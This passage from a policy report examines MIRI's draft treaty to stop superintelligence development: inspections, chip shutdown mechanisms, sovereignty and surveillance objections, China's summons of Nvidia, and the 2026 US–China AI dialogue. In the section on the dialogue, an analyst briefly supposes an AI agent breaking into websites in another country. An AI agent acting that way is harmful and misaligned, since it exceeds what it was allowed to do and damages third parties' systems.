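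None of this is ready for use between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. MIRI's paper cites a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms robust enough for use against states that might cheat secretly. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these mechanisms.

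### Inspectors and challenge inspections

Rival states have accepted foreign inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated factories around the clock. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them, without entering the plant. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. However, the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

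Monitoring a site's gate protects secrets well, but it works better for missiles than for AI, because a missile has to leave the factory through the gate and a finished model can be sent out over a cable. Scher and colleagues think that measurements from outside a data centre give some clues, but that reliable proof would probably need cameras, people or devices inside.

Challenge inspections cover sites that a state has not declared. In the MIRI draft, any member with credible information can request one. The suspected state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspection team. Each country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

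The procedure's weak point is that the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Even so, the convention's members do not appear to have ever used challenge inspections, perhaps because a public accusation has diplomatic consequences and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

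A stricter rule might not help much, since neither country is likely to let foreigners into a secret military site just because a committee outvoted it. If one country uses its veto, the other at least learns something and could then rely on its own intelligence or leave the treaty. The draft supports this by requiring the technical body to share all its information with both governments and by forbidding members to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance.

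| Proposed answer | Closest experience | State of testing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from both sides | Nuclear arms treaties | No known use between rivals |
| Jointly checked measuring devices | Cameras, sensors and seals of the nuclear inspectors | Would need years of development |
| Mutually verified data centre | None on this scale | A proposal |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | A draft procedure, apparently unused even for chemical weapons |

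### The sovereignty objection

An American or Chinese leader could accept every warning about superintelligence and still refuse inspections and shutdowns. A rival that could switch off a country's chips could use that power in a crisis unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan. The rival might never have to act, because the threat alone would weaken the country in negotiations.

Smaller countries have a different complaint. France and India would have no vote unless the first two members admitted them to the council. The draft treaty also authorises protective actions against non-members, so a country that never joined could face an attack on its data centres. But a treaty can't take away the legal rights of a state that hasn't signed it. Nuclear safeguards already treat countries unequally, and this draft would go further by letting two powers decide which computations everyone else may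 run.

Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a country's data centres are not purely its own business. In return, they offer members the right to keep and use AI chips under supervision. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, with a public statement of its purpose and the conditions for ending it, and the council would review it afterwards. The review is a weak safeguard against the most powerful members, since a finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's consent.

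The first reply is the strongest, but only for a government that shares the view of the danger held by the treaty's proponents. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. A leader who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably consider a foreign-held off switch the greater risk.

Making the power mutual would meet part of the objection. To discourage withdrawal from a treaty, Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let each country permanently disable the other's large clusters. Another option is to place important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Either arrangement would put both sides at risk, much as nuclear deterrence does. The two sides would not be equally exposed, however, because the United States has far more chips to lose, while China would be trusting chips designed mostly by American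 companies.

### Who would control the controllers?

A treaty like this would also increase each government's power over its own people. Officials would have a register of every sizeable cluster, the right to refuse training runs, a list of permitted techniques, and files on AI researchers. A government could use these to deny AI to its opponents while keeping the best systems for itself. The draft has no end date, and governments rarely give up emergency powers willingly. Two states, one of them a one-party dictatorship, would jointly decide what scientists everywhere may study.

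Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan are open to authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people could gain unrivalled economic and military power. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

This defence is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely soon and would obey a small group. If it is decades away, the treaty creates the surveillance long before anyone needs the protection. A narrower treaty that audited only large data centres and left research alone would give governments much less power over individuals, but the proposal rejects this option because better algorithms would steadily make its threshold less effective. Disagreements about the treaty are therefore often about how fast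 AI will advance and how dangerous it will be, rather than about inspections.

### China's questions to Nvidia

China has already objected to the possibility that outsiders could track or disable chips on its territory. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down its chips, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and ordered Nvidia to explain itself and submit documents.

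It did not name the experts, but it did refer to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act aims to require. The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* reported that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would let someone control them remotely. No public finding appears to have followed.

Commerce may have played a part, since Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Whatever China's motives, the episode shows how hard it would be to introduce a shutdown mechanism that only the United States controlled. It is weaker evidence about a mutual mechanism, because nobody had offered China one.

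China's later behaviour was mixed. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. The Financial Times then reported, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*, that Chinese customs officers were stopping deliveries and that officials had told companies to buy the chip only when strictly necessary. Reuters could not verify the report at the time. But by May 2026 the American government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

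The same article describes an unusual negotiation over those sales. Early in 2026, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to impose, and Nvidia collected comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies. Nvidia's top lawyer then presented their position to American officials. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of his testimony, and it is unclear whether the department changed the conditions in response. Chinese companies were willing to discuss American conditions on chips they wanted, though an export condition is much less intrusive than an on-site inspection by foreign officials.

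### The US–China dialogue

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The American text calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly the same in content. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording.

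Neither text mentions inspecting data centres, counting chips or limiting training. The White House also did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted.

Analysts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the United States and China to set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but not to agree on broad AI rules. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close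 enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on restraint.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports his remarks but no agreement on verification. Neither government appears to have published results from the meeting due that month or accepted foreign inspection of its data centres.

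This is an early step on MIRI's own scale. Scher and colleagues imagine a path that begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels and only later reaches inspections and binding limits. Along the way, the two governments would confidentially tell each other once a year where their most important AI systems run and how large those data centres are. They would also announce training runs above an agreed size in advance. Neither step would give foreigners access to a data centre, but each government could compare the other's list with its own satellite images and chip sales records, and ask about any large site missing from the list.
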